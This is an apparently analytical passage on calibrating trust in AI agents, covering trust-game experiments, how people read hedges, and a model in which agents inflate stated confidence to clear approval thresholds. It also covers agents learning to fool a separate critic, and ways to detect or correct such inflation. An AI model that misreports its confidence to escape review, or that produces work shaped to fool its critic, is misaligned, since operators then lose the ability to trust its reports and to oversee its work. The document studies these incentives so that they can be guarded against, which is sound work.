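The four more capable models made roughly 60 to 85% fewer checks on their teammates, including D, when D was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, and Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether the drop for GPT-5.4-mini is statistically significant. Not all of the reduction is trust in D, because a model with a memory also learns that the other copies of itself are reliable and how the game usually goes.

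The last column is better evidence that D's record matters. After a single failure in the first game, Gemini 3.1 Pro went on checking as much as its memoryless copy, although D made no further mistakes. GPT-5.1 and Opus were in between. One early failure made no difference to how much Sonnet checked, an exception that Chen doesn't discuss. The samples are small, with 5 runs per model when D was always right and 10 for each pattern of failures.

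Models can also lose trust in a partner after it has formed. When D was right for three games and then wrong in two, Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game instead of 1.33, and Sonnet 2.87 instead of 2.20. Trust recovered more slowly than it formed. Models reduced their checks on a partner with a clean record within a few games, but after an early failure most were still checking more than that reduced level at the end of the eleven games.

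Models also differ in which teammates they check after a failure. After D's one early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% when it had no memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed 28%, up from 3%. The two Claude models still spread their checks over the whole team, so they also spent coins checking teammates that had never been wrong.

Trust improved scores in this game. GPT-5.1 had the highest score under every pattern of failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and had the lowest score throughout, and when D sometimes failed, 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. But the game penalizes delay, and D was wrong in at most three games out of eleven. An operator whose agent might delete a database faces different risks. Even in this game, the best policy depended on D's reliability. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Sonnet when D was reliable (3.79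 coins against 3.08), but lower after D failed twice early on (1.92 against 2.71).

### Failures in a row

Chen also kept the number of failures at two and changed their timing. D was wrong in games 1 and 2 in one schedule, and in games 1 and 5 in another. The two Claude models made about the same number of checks under both schedules, but aimed more of them at D when its failures were adjacent than when they were spread out (53% versus 37% for Opus, and 57% versus 24% for Sonnet). Sonnet's 24% is no higher than its share after a single failure. Chen's explanation is that the models carry their memories as a compressed story, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable" but two separate failures do not.

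The result is less secure for Opus than for Sonnet. Each average covers nine games, because it leaves out those in which D was wrong. In three of the nine under the spread schedule, D had failed only once so far. If Opus behaved in those three as it did after a single failure, it aimed about 43% of its checks at D in the other six, not far below 53%. A third schedule put the two failures next to each other in games 4 and 5. Excluding the three games before them, Opus aimed roughly 35% of its checks at D, which is less than with spread failures. Sonnet's result holds in both comparisons. Chen gives no such table for the other four models, but describes the pattern as clearest in the Claude models.

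### What readers take from an explanation

D can't persuade its teammates of anything, because they see only which answers it endorses. But people who use an agent read what it writes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 people could judge a model's answers from its explanations. The participants saw questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The study compared these estimates with the models' own token probabilities, which the participants couldn't see.

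The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' estimates had AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, and on the multiple-choice questions they were mostly too high. In a UC Irvine statement (2025) on the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers calls these two shortfalls the discrimination gap and the calibration gap. The models are old, but the comparison is about what readers can learn from fluent text, and newer models are just as fluent.

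Across the three models, readers were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and least confident when they saw no reasoning, only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasoning, a difference that could be chance.

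Readers did respond to hedges. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates for which the model's wording matched its token probabilities, both gaps narrowed. But the participants' own answers to the questions did not improve. A hedge is useful only to someone who can check the answer or find a better one, and the participants knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a good one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions.

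An AI agent that never mentions its confidence will probably sound fairly sure. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five annotators gave a sentence with no mention of confidence an average probability of 78%, compared with 90% for one that began "I'm positive" and 55% for one that began "If I recall correctly, it might have been". The sample is tiny, with only five annotators and one sentence of each kind.

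### Hedges in the right and wrong places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a more recent experiment with 210 participants. An AI worker had to pick the puzzle piece that a human described, such as "the pink spiral piece", from 24 similar ones. Participants read recorded exchanges and decided, in the human's role, whether to accept each move. The worker had chosen the right piece 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves. The last column is calculated on the assumption that participants saw the average mix of right and wrong moves.

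| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | All moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's original message | 79% | 78% | 79% |
| Message and exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 65% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 50% |
| The same, with hedges where the worker was unsure | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 43% |

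People who read the original message accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. A precise description helped because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Hedges on wrong moves helped further, and people who read these hedges judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

But Poelitz and colleagues needed the answer key to place those hedges. In the fourth version they used the worker's own uncertainty instead, which was a poor guide: 69% of the moves it flagged were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. Hedging right moves cut their acceptance from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of unhedged wrong moves rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. People told right moves from wrong ones much less well than with accurately placed hedges, and no better than with the description alone.

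An operator who instructs an agent to hedge more should expect a similar result unless testing has already shown that the agent's stated confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Participants in this experiment judged recordings and lost nothing if they chose badly, so people with something at stake may be more careful.

### Punishing a confident error

None of these experiments directly compares a confident error with an otherwise identical hedged one. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence percentage. They bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right, then learned the outcome. In the control group, about 30% of the answers were wrong, but the wrong answers had low confidence percentages, between 20%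 and 55%. Participants in this group learned to use the percentages and raised their bets.

Another group saw five wrong answers in a row, each given with 70% to 100% confidence, starting at the eleventh question. Their bets averaged 5 cents, against 7 in the control group. They also became worse at judging which answers were right (78% against 89%) and earned less per question for the rest of the game. Right answers given with too little confidence did less damage to trust. People therefore tolerate hedged errors and react strongly to confident ones, at least when they see the results. The comparison isn't perfect, because the group that saw confident errors also saw three or four more errors than it otherwise would have.

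An overconfident AI can keep people's trust when they don't learn the outcomes. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 70% for one group of 42 and 80% for another. Without feedback, only 26% of the second group noticed that the AI was overconfident, and the group rated it no less trustworthy than the first group did. The second group followed wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for the first, and the advice improved their accuracy by 7 points instead of 12.

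In a second experiment, participants saw the result of every practice task and also read that the AI was overconfident. This time 74% noticed the overconfidence. It isn't clear whether the feedback or the warning had more effect, and the collaboration was no more successful, because people now rejected good advice as well as bad. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found a similar pattern in exploratory analyses of people who saw outcomes. Their trust rose as they watched an accurate system, but dropped just after they had made a mistake by following its advice.

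Many users of agents are closer to the people without feedback. They see a finished report or patch, but any error in it may surface weeks later in somebody else's work, and they can't lower the agent's rating for a mistake they don't know about.

### Ratings partly measure presentation

In the puzzle experiment, the worker's true success rate was 36%. If an operator counted every accepted move as a success, the worker's trust score would be 79% with its original messages and 50% with well-placed hedges, even though its moves were the same. The score would be least accurate when the messages were least informative.

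Longer explanations could raise a rating in the same way, and so could training an agent on the reactions of users who never learn the outcomes. To measure how much presentation affects ratings, an operator could show some users a plain summary of the work and others the agent's own report. Any difference between the two groups' ratings would be due to the wording.

Chen's game doesn't show whether other agents' ratings are equally easy to sway, because Chen didn't vary wording or stated confidence. The agents in the game reacted to conflicting answers and dead volunteers, and few raters have that kind of evidence. Wording could easily sway a language model that rates only by reading the output, such as Cairn's. Until someone tests this, an operator shouldn't treat a rating from another agent as a checked outcome.

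### How trust should move

Some of the habits in these experiments are reasonable. For example, trust can recover slowly after a failure without anyone holding a grudge. In the Beta model, a newcomer with a clean record reaches a score of 0.90 after 8 successes, while one that fails its first task needs 17 successes to reach the same score. Penalties that count a failure several times, such as those in Nomotic's scheme, slow recovery further.

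The lasting suspicion after adjacent failures is harder to justify. If D's success rate is constant, the order of its results carries no information. If the rate can change, older failures should matter less, and by the end of the eleven games the adjacent failures are the older ones. A Beta ledger with a forgetting factor of 0.9 would give D a score of 0.80 after adjacent failures and 0.79 after spread ones. Failures in a row may also share a cause, such as an outage, in which case they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Extra checks make sense just after the second failure, when D may still be malfunctioning, but much less sense after nine successes.

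A confident error should count the same as a hedged one in an agent's record of successes, but more in its record of confidence. One error says little in the second record, because a calibrated agent that claims 85% confidence is wrong about one time in seven. Five in a row would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Participants in a study by Dhuliawala and colleagues bet roughly in line with this. A single confident error had no clear effect on their bets, and five had a large one. But their distrust lasted too long. In the final 20 questions, after at least 25 well-calibrated answers, people who had seen the five errors still bet 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8 for those who had seen none.

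When the confident errors were confined to either mathematics or trivia, participants also reduced their bets on the other subject, by a little over half as much. Some spillover is sensible, since the same system answers both kinds of question, but the right amount depends on how strongly its success rates in the two subjects are correlated. The participants had no way to know this, but an operator who keeps separate records for each subject can measure it. Everett and colleagues note that people lose trust especially quickly after errors on tasks they consider easy. A person who fails at an easy task will probably fail at harder ones, but this inference is weaker for an AI agent, because the tasks that are hard for it are often not the ones that are hard for people.

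These experiments show little about how idle time affects trust. They measured how trust changed with new results within one session or one series of games, and none tested what happens after a month without any. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken both strong trust and strong distrust. If so, people's trust would change more like a score in a ledger that fades toward its prior than like a score under Microsoft's hourly deductions.

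## What happens when autonomy depends on stated confidence

None of the deployed scores described so far takes stated confidence into account. If an operator lets an agent skip review whenever it claims at least 90% confidence, the agent has a reason to claim 90%. The coding agents that predicted their own success on SWE-bench Pro were badly overconfident even without such a reason. If high claims lead to approval and approval leads to reward, training will favour high claims, even if the agent isn't scheming.

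Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, work out how large the exaggeration should be. In their model, an agent pays a Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence and receives a benefit when the operator approves its work. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the agent states $r$, its expected reward is

$$-w_C\,(r-p)^2 + w_A\,q(r),$$

where $w_C$ is the weight of the penalty, $w_A$ is the benefit of approval and $q(r)$ is the chance of approval at a stated confidence of $r$. (This leaves out the part of the Brier penalty that the agent can't change and treats all tasks as equally valuable.) The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so without the second term the agent does best to state $r = p$.

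### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose the chance of approval equals the stated confidence, so that the operator approves 80% of the tasks on which the agent claims 80%. Then $q(r) = r$, and setting the derivative of the reward to zero gives

$$-2w_C(r-p) + w_A = 0, \qquad r = p + \frac{w_A}{2w_C}.$$

With $p = 0.7$, $w_C = 1$ and $w_A = 0.2$, the best report is 0.8. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 adds 0.01 to the penalty and 0.02 to the expected benefit. A small exaggeration always brings a net gain because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the benefit grows in proportion to it. Doubling $w_C$ only halves the exaggeration.

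This kind of exaggeration is fairly harmless because it is the same for every task, and an operator who knows its size can subtract it. This doesn't work near the top of the scale, where the agent claims 100% for every task with a true chance of 90% or more.

A fixed threshold does more damage. With a threshold of 0.9 and $w_C = 1$, the same agent, whose true chance is 0.7, has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21 if it states 0.7 and 0.25 if it states 0.9. Inflating therefore adds $(0.9-0.7)^2 = 0.04$ to the penalty, and the agent gains by doing it whenever approval is worth more than that. In that case it does best to state exactly 0.9, since a higher number would increase the penalty with no further benefit.

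| True chance of success | Cost of claiming 90% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.0025 |
| 89% | 0.0001 |

If approval is worth 0.05, the agent claims 90% on every task with a true chance of success between about 68% and 90%. A heavier penalty narrows this band, but no finite penalty eliminates it. The operator can't correct the exaggeration by subtracting a constant, because the agent claims 90% for both a 70% task and an 89% task.

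In the first section, Agent B's user saved 300 minutes by checking only the 40 tasks on which the agent stated 57.5% confidence, instead of all 100. If Agent B claimed 90% on those 40 tasks, it would incur a penalty of 0.106 per task. If approval were worth more to it than that penalty, it would claim 90% on all 40, and a user who trusted those claims would lose 1,000 more minutes than by checking all 100 tasks.

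### The trilemma

Lovén and colleagues describe three properties an operator might want in an agent. A helpful agent chooses the most valuable action for each task, a calibrated agent states its true chance of success, and a fully autonomous agent gets approval for everything it does. They prove that no agent can have all three if, on some tasks, its most valuable action has a chance of success below the approval threshold.

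For the proof, suppose the most valuable action is a database migration with a 70% chance of success. An agent that chooses it and honestly states 70% won't pass a 90% threshold, so it has to wait for a person and isn't fully autonomous. It can get approval by claiming 90%, but then it isn't calibrated. Or it can choose a smaller job, such as trying the migration on a copy of the database, and honestly claim 95%, but this gives up helpfulness because the job is less valuable.

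Put this way, the impossibility is hardly alarming. No sensible operator would give full autonomy to an agent with a 30% chance of ruining a database, and Lovén and colleagues call the result a structural trade-off, not a catastrophic failure. The incentive matters more, because it can lead the agent to give up calibration, the loss an operator is least likely to notice.

An operator who knows the size of the incentive can respond by raising the threshold. To approve only tasks with a true chance of at least $m$, the operator sets it at

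$$m + \sqrt{w_A/w_C}.$$

For example, if $m$ is 0.7 and $w_A/w_C$ is 0.04, the threshold is 0.9. The agent claims 90% for every task whose true chance of success is between 70% and 90%, and these tasks are approved, as the operator intended. Below 70%, the agent loses more by lying than it gains from approval. Every approval decision is therefore correct, even though many of the stated numbers are false. Lovén and colleagues prove that approving in proportion to confidence can't do as well, so an operator acting in its own interest will choose the kind of rule that produces false claims.

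This response works only under narrow conditions. The threshold can't exceed 1, so for the 90% standard in the running example, the benefit of approval can be at most a hundredth of the calibration weight. The benefit also has to be the same for every task. Most operators buy their agents from a developer who doesn't publish the rewards used in training, so they don't know $w_A/w_C$.

### How many outcomes it takes to notice

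An operator can look for exaggeration by comparing stated confidence with the success rate. The success rate in $K$ checked outcomes has a typical error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. To make a gap of size $d$ stand out, that error has to be a fraction of $d$, so $K$ has to grow in proportion to $1/d^2$. Lovén and colleagues show that

$$K = \frac{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{d^2}$$

outcomes are always enough to keep the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a missed exaggeration below $\varepsilon$. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The last column is a standard approximation for an agent that claims 90%, which needs fewer outcomes because the formula has to cover every possible success rate.

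| Gap | Outcomes by the formula | Approximate number for claims of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 150 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 2,400 | 470 |

An operator who checks 20 such claims a week would detect the 20-point gap in two weeks and the 5-point gap in more than five months. By then the provider may well have replaced the model. A ledger with a forgetting factor of 0.9 would never reliably detect either gap, because it holds at most 10 results' worth of evidence.

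The outcomes also have to come from tasks the agent claimed to be 90% sure of, and those tasks skip review, so the operator has to check a random sample of approved tasks. If the operator checks one in ten, collecting 470 outcomes takes 4,700 approved tasks. Exaggeration is easier to detect when the agent claims 100%, because a single failure disproves the claim.

An agent that sincerely overrates itself produces the same gap between stated confidence and actual success as one whose training rewarded it for getting past a threshold. The spread of the claims is better evidence of the cause. If they cluster just above 90%, and the cluster moves to 95% after the operator raises the threshold and tells the agent, then the threshold is influencing the claims. If the cluster stays at 90%, the agent may still have learned to aim there in training.

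### Choosing among a model's answers

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions without training an agent. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answer 100 questions on arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. For each question they collected 32 answers with each of five random seeds, for a total of 16,000. They then used a formula to choose the best of the first $N$ answers. The formula gave each answer a Brier penalty, based on whether the answer was right, and a bonus if its confidence reached the threshold. They tested 540 configurations, combining six values of $N$, six sizes of bonus, three thresholds and the five seeds, all using the same pool of answers.

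Without a bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the Brier score compared with taking the first (an effect of 1.31 standard deviations). With the largest bonus, four times the calibration weight, the Brier score was 41% worse than without a bonus (1.10 standard deviations). The chosen answers also clustered just above the threshold. On questions the model got right less than 70% of the time, 66% of the chosen answers had confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% without selection. The exaggeration grew with the bonus until the bonus was about as large as the calibration weight.

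The largest effect in the paper, 5.35 standard deviations, is the difference in exaggeration between questions below the threshold and questions above it. It says little about incentives. When Lovén and colleagues chose answers at random as a control, the difference was even larger (6.47), because the model was simply overconfident on hard questions. The other effects disappeared under random choice, so they do come from the selection formula. All five of the predicted effects also appeared with two other small models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B. For the harm to calibration, the effects were 0.76 and 1.06 standard deviations. (Lovén and colleagues disclose that they revised two of the five tests after first fixing them in advance.)

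Qwen had no access to the bonus and its answers never changed, so the experiment doesn't show that a model learns to exaggerate. The direction of the result was nearly certain, because a formula that adds a bonus for clearing a threshold will select more answers that clear it from almost any varied pool. The result applies most directly to developers who generate several answers and keep the best-scoring one, although they wouldn't normally know which answers are right.

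In the experiment, Lovén and colleagues measured confidence by the average probability of the answer's tokens, because the model's stated confidence barely varied. When asked how sure it was, the model gave 100% for 93% of the chosen answers and 95% for the rest. An agent's stated confidence could respond to incentives quite differently from its token probabilities.

Reinforcement learning also favours outputs that score well, so training could have the same effect as selection. But a sharp threshold may protect an agent that starts out honest. If the true chance is 70%, raising the claim to 75% slightly lowers the expected score and brings no benefit, so training that tries only small changes can leave the agent honest. Lovén and colleagues prove that training pushes an honest agent's claims upwards if the claims vary symmetrically around the truth and aren't limited to the range from 0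 to 1. They also give an example with those limits in which training at first pushes the claims down. They leave experiments on trained agents to future work.

*The Confidence Game* (2026) studies language models in a repeated game that comes closer to the situation of a deployed agent. The user can delegate a task to the agent, which may fail, or do it reliably themselves using more resources. On real tasks, strategic incentives made the models' confidence less accurate and less informative, and even a sophisticated user could recover only part of the loss. This suggests that the problem extends beyond selection formulas and that repeated interaction with the same user doesn't eliminate it.

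### Commitment

One of the two remedies Lovén and colleagues propose is commitment. Before work starts, the operator fixes a list of tasks the agent may do alone. The agent hands all other tasks, and any listed task whose true chance of success is below the threshold, to a competent person or a stronger model. The most valuable action still gets done on every task, so the only loss is in the agent's autonomy.

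The proof assumes that something forces the agent to keep to the agreement and report honestly. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's rewards don't do this. If the operator has to enforce honesty by detecting lies, the numbers in the previous table limit how well the remedy can work. The remedy also needs a delegate who does the work well, so a tired reviewer who approves nearly everything won't suffice.

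A simpler commitment does work without enforcement. If the operator bases approval only on the type of task and the agent's checked outcomes in that domain, the agent can't gain anything by changing the confidence it states. But the operator can then no longer accept the agent's surest results without checking them. For Agent B, whose overall success rate is 80%, the user would go back to checking everything and lose the 300 minutes that honest confidence had saved.

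### Separating the agent that acts from the one that reports

The other remedy keeps task-by-task approval, but a second agent, the critic, reports the chance of success instead of the agent that does the work. The critic is rewarded only for accuracy and gains nothing from approval, so it does best by reporting truthfully. Tasks whose reported chance falls below the threshold aren't done unless the operator adds someone to take them over.

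Separating the critic from the working agent removes the motive to exaggerate, but the critic still needs an accurate estimate of how likely the work is to succeed, and Lovén and colleagues assume that its estimate is exact. The SWE-bench Pro experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption, because its estimators were overconfident even though they were separate from the working agents and had no stake in approval.

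Small errors by the critic also affect approvals more than they affect its Brier score. If its estimates are typically off by 5 points in either direction, that adds only 0.0025 to the score. But if the tasks' true chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the critic will approve about 2% of all tasks by mistake. Halving its typical error cuts the addition to the Brier score to a quarter but only halves the mistaken approvals. Lovén and colleagues therefore treat errors near the threshold as the main constraint on the design. An operator should measure the failure rate among approved tasks directly instead of relying on a good calibration figure.

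The two roles also have to stay separate in training. If a developer rewards the working agent for getting past the critic, the agent may learn to produce work that merely looks convincing to the critic. Real critics can be fooled this way because they only estimate the chance of success. An agent could likewise learn to produce the kind of run that a statistical critic such as HTC scores highly.

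### Earlier work on forecasts that drive decisions

A version of this problem arises in decision markets, where experts predict the results of several options and a company picks the best. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with solar and wind power. The market's estimate of the chance of profit is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert says so, the company builds wind, nobody learns how solar would have done, and the expert earns nothing for the correction. If the expert also claims that wind is hopeless, the company builds solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert expects a reward of 2/9.

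Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule guarantees honest forecasts if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty requires giving every option some chance of being chosen, however small, and they keep forecasts honest by dividing the score by that chance. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be graded and the ones less likely to be graded count for more. The drawback is that the company must sometimes choose an option it believes is worse.

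An operator who scores only approved work creates a similar problem. An honest agent with a 92% chance of success expects a Brier penalty of 0.074 if its work is approved and scored. If approval is worth less than that, the agent does better to claim 80% and avoid being scored. Following Chen and colleagues, the operator could let one in 20 blocked tasks, chosen at random, go ahead, preferably on a copy of the system, and count its score 20 times. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests avoiding this randomness by asking for forecasts of something the operator can observe whatever the decision. For a patch, that could be whether it passes tests that the operator runs on every patch.

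These methods make the scores fair, but Chen and colleagues' model assumes that experts care only about their scores. Lovén and colleagues point out that random selection doesn't help when the agent benefits from the approval itself. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, addresses that case with the example of a weather forecaster who advises a mayor on whether to hold a ceremony outdoors, and whose relatives own a banquet hall. If the mayor knows exactly what the forecaster gains from each decision, a compensating payment can make an honest forecast the forecaster's best choice again.

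If an agent values approval at 0.1, the developer could credit it with 0.1 whenever its work is blocked, so that approval makes no difference to its reward. If the developer wrongly estimates the value at 0.08, approval still brings a benefit of 0.02, and the agent inflates its claims on tasks with a true chance of success between about 76% and 90%. Without compensation, that range would start at 58%. Boutilier proves more generally that the less the decision maker knows about the expert's stake, the weaker the guarantee of honesty. His method also requires the outcome to be observed whatever the decision, so the developer would have to score blocked tasks as well.

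### Assumptions open to attack

An agent has an incentive to exaggerate only if approval benefits it even when the work is likely to fail. In Lovén and colleagues' model, the reward for an approved task can't be negative, so the agent loses only its Brier penalty when it fails. A developer could change this by scoring approved work like a test with a confidence target of 0.9, where a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 9. With a 70% chance of success, the agent in the earlier example would then lose 2 points on average if approved, so it would do best to state 70% and let a person decide. The trilemma still holds because the task remains blocked, but the agent no longer has a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

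This wouldn't help an agent that misjudges its own chances, which the model assumes agents know exactly. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families about 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. But when they asked about the same answers again in equivalent words, stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, enough to reverse 4% to 9% of decisions at a threshold of 80%. A deliberate exaggeration of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from that variation. An operator who uses a threshold should at least keep the wording of the question constant, or an agent could gain or lose autonomy because somebody rephrased the question.

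The trilemma also relies on Lovén and colleagues' stricter definition of calibration, which requires stated confidence to be right for each task, not just on average. Under the usual definition, the impossibility can disappear. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half its tasks and 87% on the other half. If it claims 91% every time, it is calibrated in the same uninformative way as Agent C, clears a 90% threshold on every task and never has to choose a less valuable action. It also gets approval for the 87% tasks, which the threshold was supposed to stop. The operator would have to compare success rates between types of task to find the problem.

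## Lowering trust in one domain, worked through

An operator can combine the sounder parts of these schemes into a procedure that lowers an agent's trust score only in domains where checked outcomes justify it.

1. In each domain, log the confidence the agent states on every task, and check a random sample of the results.
2. Subtract the success rate from the average stated confidence. Treat the gap as real only if it is more than about twice its standard error, which is the typical size of its chance variation.
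3. Where the gap is real, replace the stated confidence with the observed success rate, or with a correction fitted to outcomes in the same domain.
4. Let the agent work unchecked only if that estimate clears the threshold $1 - c/L$ with some margin for uncertainty.
5. Give old results less weight, and cut back the record when the model changes or the results suddenly get worse.
6. Keep checking the work in any domain where the agent has lost autonomy, so that it can earn it back.

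The agent and results in this section are invented. The agent fixes bugs (Domain A) and writes database queries for business reports (Domain B). A check takes 10 minutes, as before, but a missed error now wastes 50 minutes instead of 100. Accepting work unchecked therefore saves time on average when the work's chance of being right is above 1 − 10/50, or 80%.

| | Domain A (bug fixes) | Domain B (queries) |
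|---|---|---|
| Checked tasks | 200 | 50 |
| Right | 176 | 33 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Success rate | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Confidence gap | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Standard error | 0.023 | 0.067 |
| 95% interval for the success rate | 0.83 to 0.92 | 0.52 to 0.78 |

The standard error is again $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the success rate and $n$ is the number of checked tasks. In Domain A the gap is smaller than one standard error, and a perfectly calibrated agent would show a gap that large about one time in three. In Domain B the gap is 3.6 standard errors. If the agent's 90% were accurate, it would make 17 or more errors in 50 queries about four times in a million.

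The agent's overall success rate is 84% (209 out of 250), which is above the threshold and so obscures the problem. An operator who relied on that rate and stopped checking the queries would lose 1,700 minutes per 100 queries to missed errors, whereas checking all 100 would take 1,000 minutes.

When an operator checks many domains separately, some will look overconfident by chance. If ten domains are all well calibrated, there is about a one in five chance that at least one shows overconfidence of more than two standard errors. An operator with that many domains could require a gap of three standard errors, or draw a fresh sample before lowering trust. Domain B would be found overconfident under either test.

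### From the gap to an action

Nothing changes in Domain A. At 88%, skipping the checks loses about 600 minutes per 100 bug fixes, while checking them all takes 1,000. Even the lower end of the interval is above 80%.

In Domain B, the operator replaces 0.90 with the new estimate, 0.66, which lowers trust without anyone choosing the size of a penalty. The estimate and the upper end of its interval are both below the threshold, so a person checks every query from now on.

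If the operator had checked only 10 queries and found 7 right, the gap would be 0.20 with a standard error of 0.145. That would be too uncertain to justify changing the estimate, so the operator should check more queries first. The operator should lower the agent's permission level when a check would come too late to prevent harm. If a query only reads data, a person can review it before anyone uses the report, but reviewing a query after it has deleted records can't prevent the loss. The agent should therefore lose permission to run queries that delete records and only propose them.

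Sometimes the operator can let the agent keep part of its autonomy. Suppose the agent's 90% stated confidence was an average of two levels. It stated 97% on 25 queries and got 22 (88%) right, and it stated 83% on the other 25 and got 11 (44%) right. Accepting the 97% answers and checking the rest would take 400 minutes, compared with 500 for checking all 50. But 22 out of 25 is weak evidence, with an interval from 70% to 96%. The operator would need about 100 outcomes at the same accuracy for the lower end to reach 80%.

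### If confidence can be corrected, why penalise it?

When an agent's confidence ranks its work well, a penalty for overconfidence is largely unnecessary, because an operator who can translate 97% into 88% doesn't need the agent's numbers to be right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that its agents were consistently overconfident but that their confidence was useful for ranking. It recommends recalibrating that confidence before anyone reads it as a probability.

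Recalibration needs enough checked outcomes from the right domain. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested what happens when the outcomes come from a different one. The study used eight small language models to judge whether another model's answers were correct, and moved corrections between eight domains such as mathematics, summarising and code, making 448 transfers. Platt scaling fitted to 24 answers from one domain made the Brier score in the new domain worse than no correction in 34% of transfers. When it was fitted to just 16 answers from the new domain, it did harm in 12%. Temperature scaling, which fits one number instead of two, was safer in both cases (13% and 9%). A small sample from the right domain is therefore more useful than a correction borrowed from another, and with so few outcomes the simpler formula is the better choice.

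A correction for overconfidence also works only if the pattern of overconfidence stays the same. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), corrections learned on school mathematics problems helped on a harder version of the problems, but corrections learned on the harder version generally made calibration worse on the easier one. An agent whose claims follow the operator's approval threshold is an especially bad candidate for correction, because the correction goes out of date whenever the threshold changes.

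No correction of this kind can make confidence scores distinguish successes from failures if they didn't already, as Kaddour and colleagues found with GPT-5.2-Codex. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), Platt scaling compressed all of a model's confidence scores into the range 0.56 to 0.61. The calibration error was only 0.021, but the AUROC was 0.481, slightly worse than guessing.

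A high success rate doesn't ensure that a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of one set of questions correctly, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. Reasoning models tend to have the same weakness. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes their stated confidence as concentrated on a few high values whether or not their answers are right.

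Better ranking has to come from new information or new training. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trained a small model to match its confidence to the eventual outcome of each run. The AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 across three simulated environments. Some of that gain came from the model recognising how far along a run was. With the effects of run depth and output length removed, the trained model's AUROC was 0.63–0.81, still an improvement. An agent's developer can retrain it this way, but an operator who buys the agent can't.

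If the agent in Domain B reports 90% confidence on every query, recalibration lowers each figure to 66%, and a person has to check them all. The agent therefore already loses autonomy because its confidence is uninformative. A separate penalty is useful to a developer during training and to an operator choosing between two agents with equal success rates. It is also useful as a temporary restriction while a correction is unstable or rests on too few outcomes, because during that time the agent's stated confidence shouldn't exempt any of its work from checking.

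### Counting one fault twice

It is tempting to start from the success rate and then deduct the confidence gap. With $s$ for the success rate and $\bar{c}$ for average stated confidence, the score would be

$$s - (\bar{c} - s) = 2s - \bar{c}.$$

For Domain B this gives 0.66 − 0.24 = 0.42. The problem is the $2s$ term, which counts each failure twice. One more failure in 50 queries lowers the success rate by 0.02 and also widens the gap by 0.02, so the score falls by 0.04.

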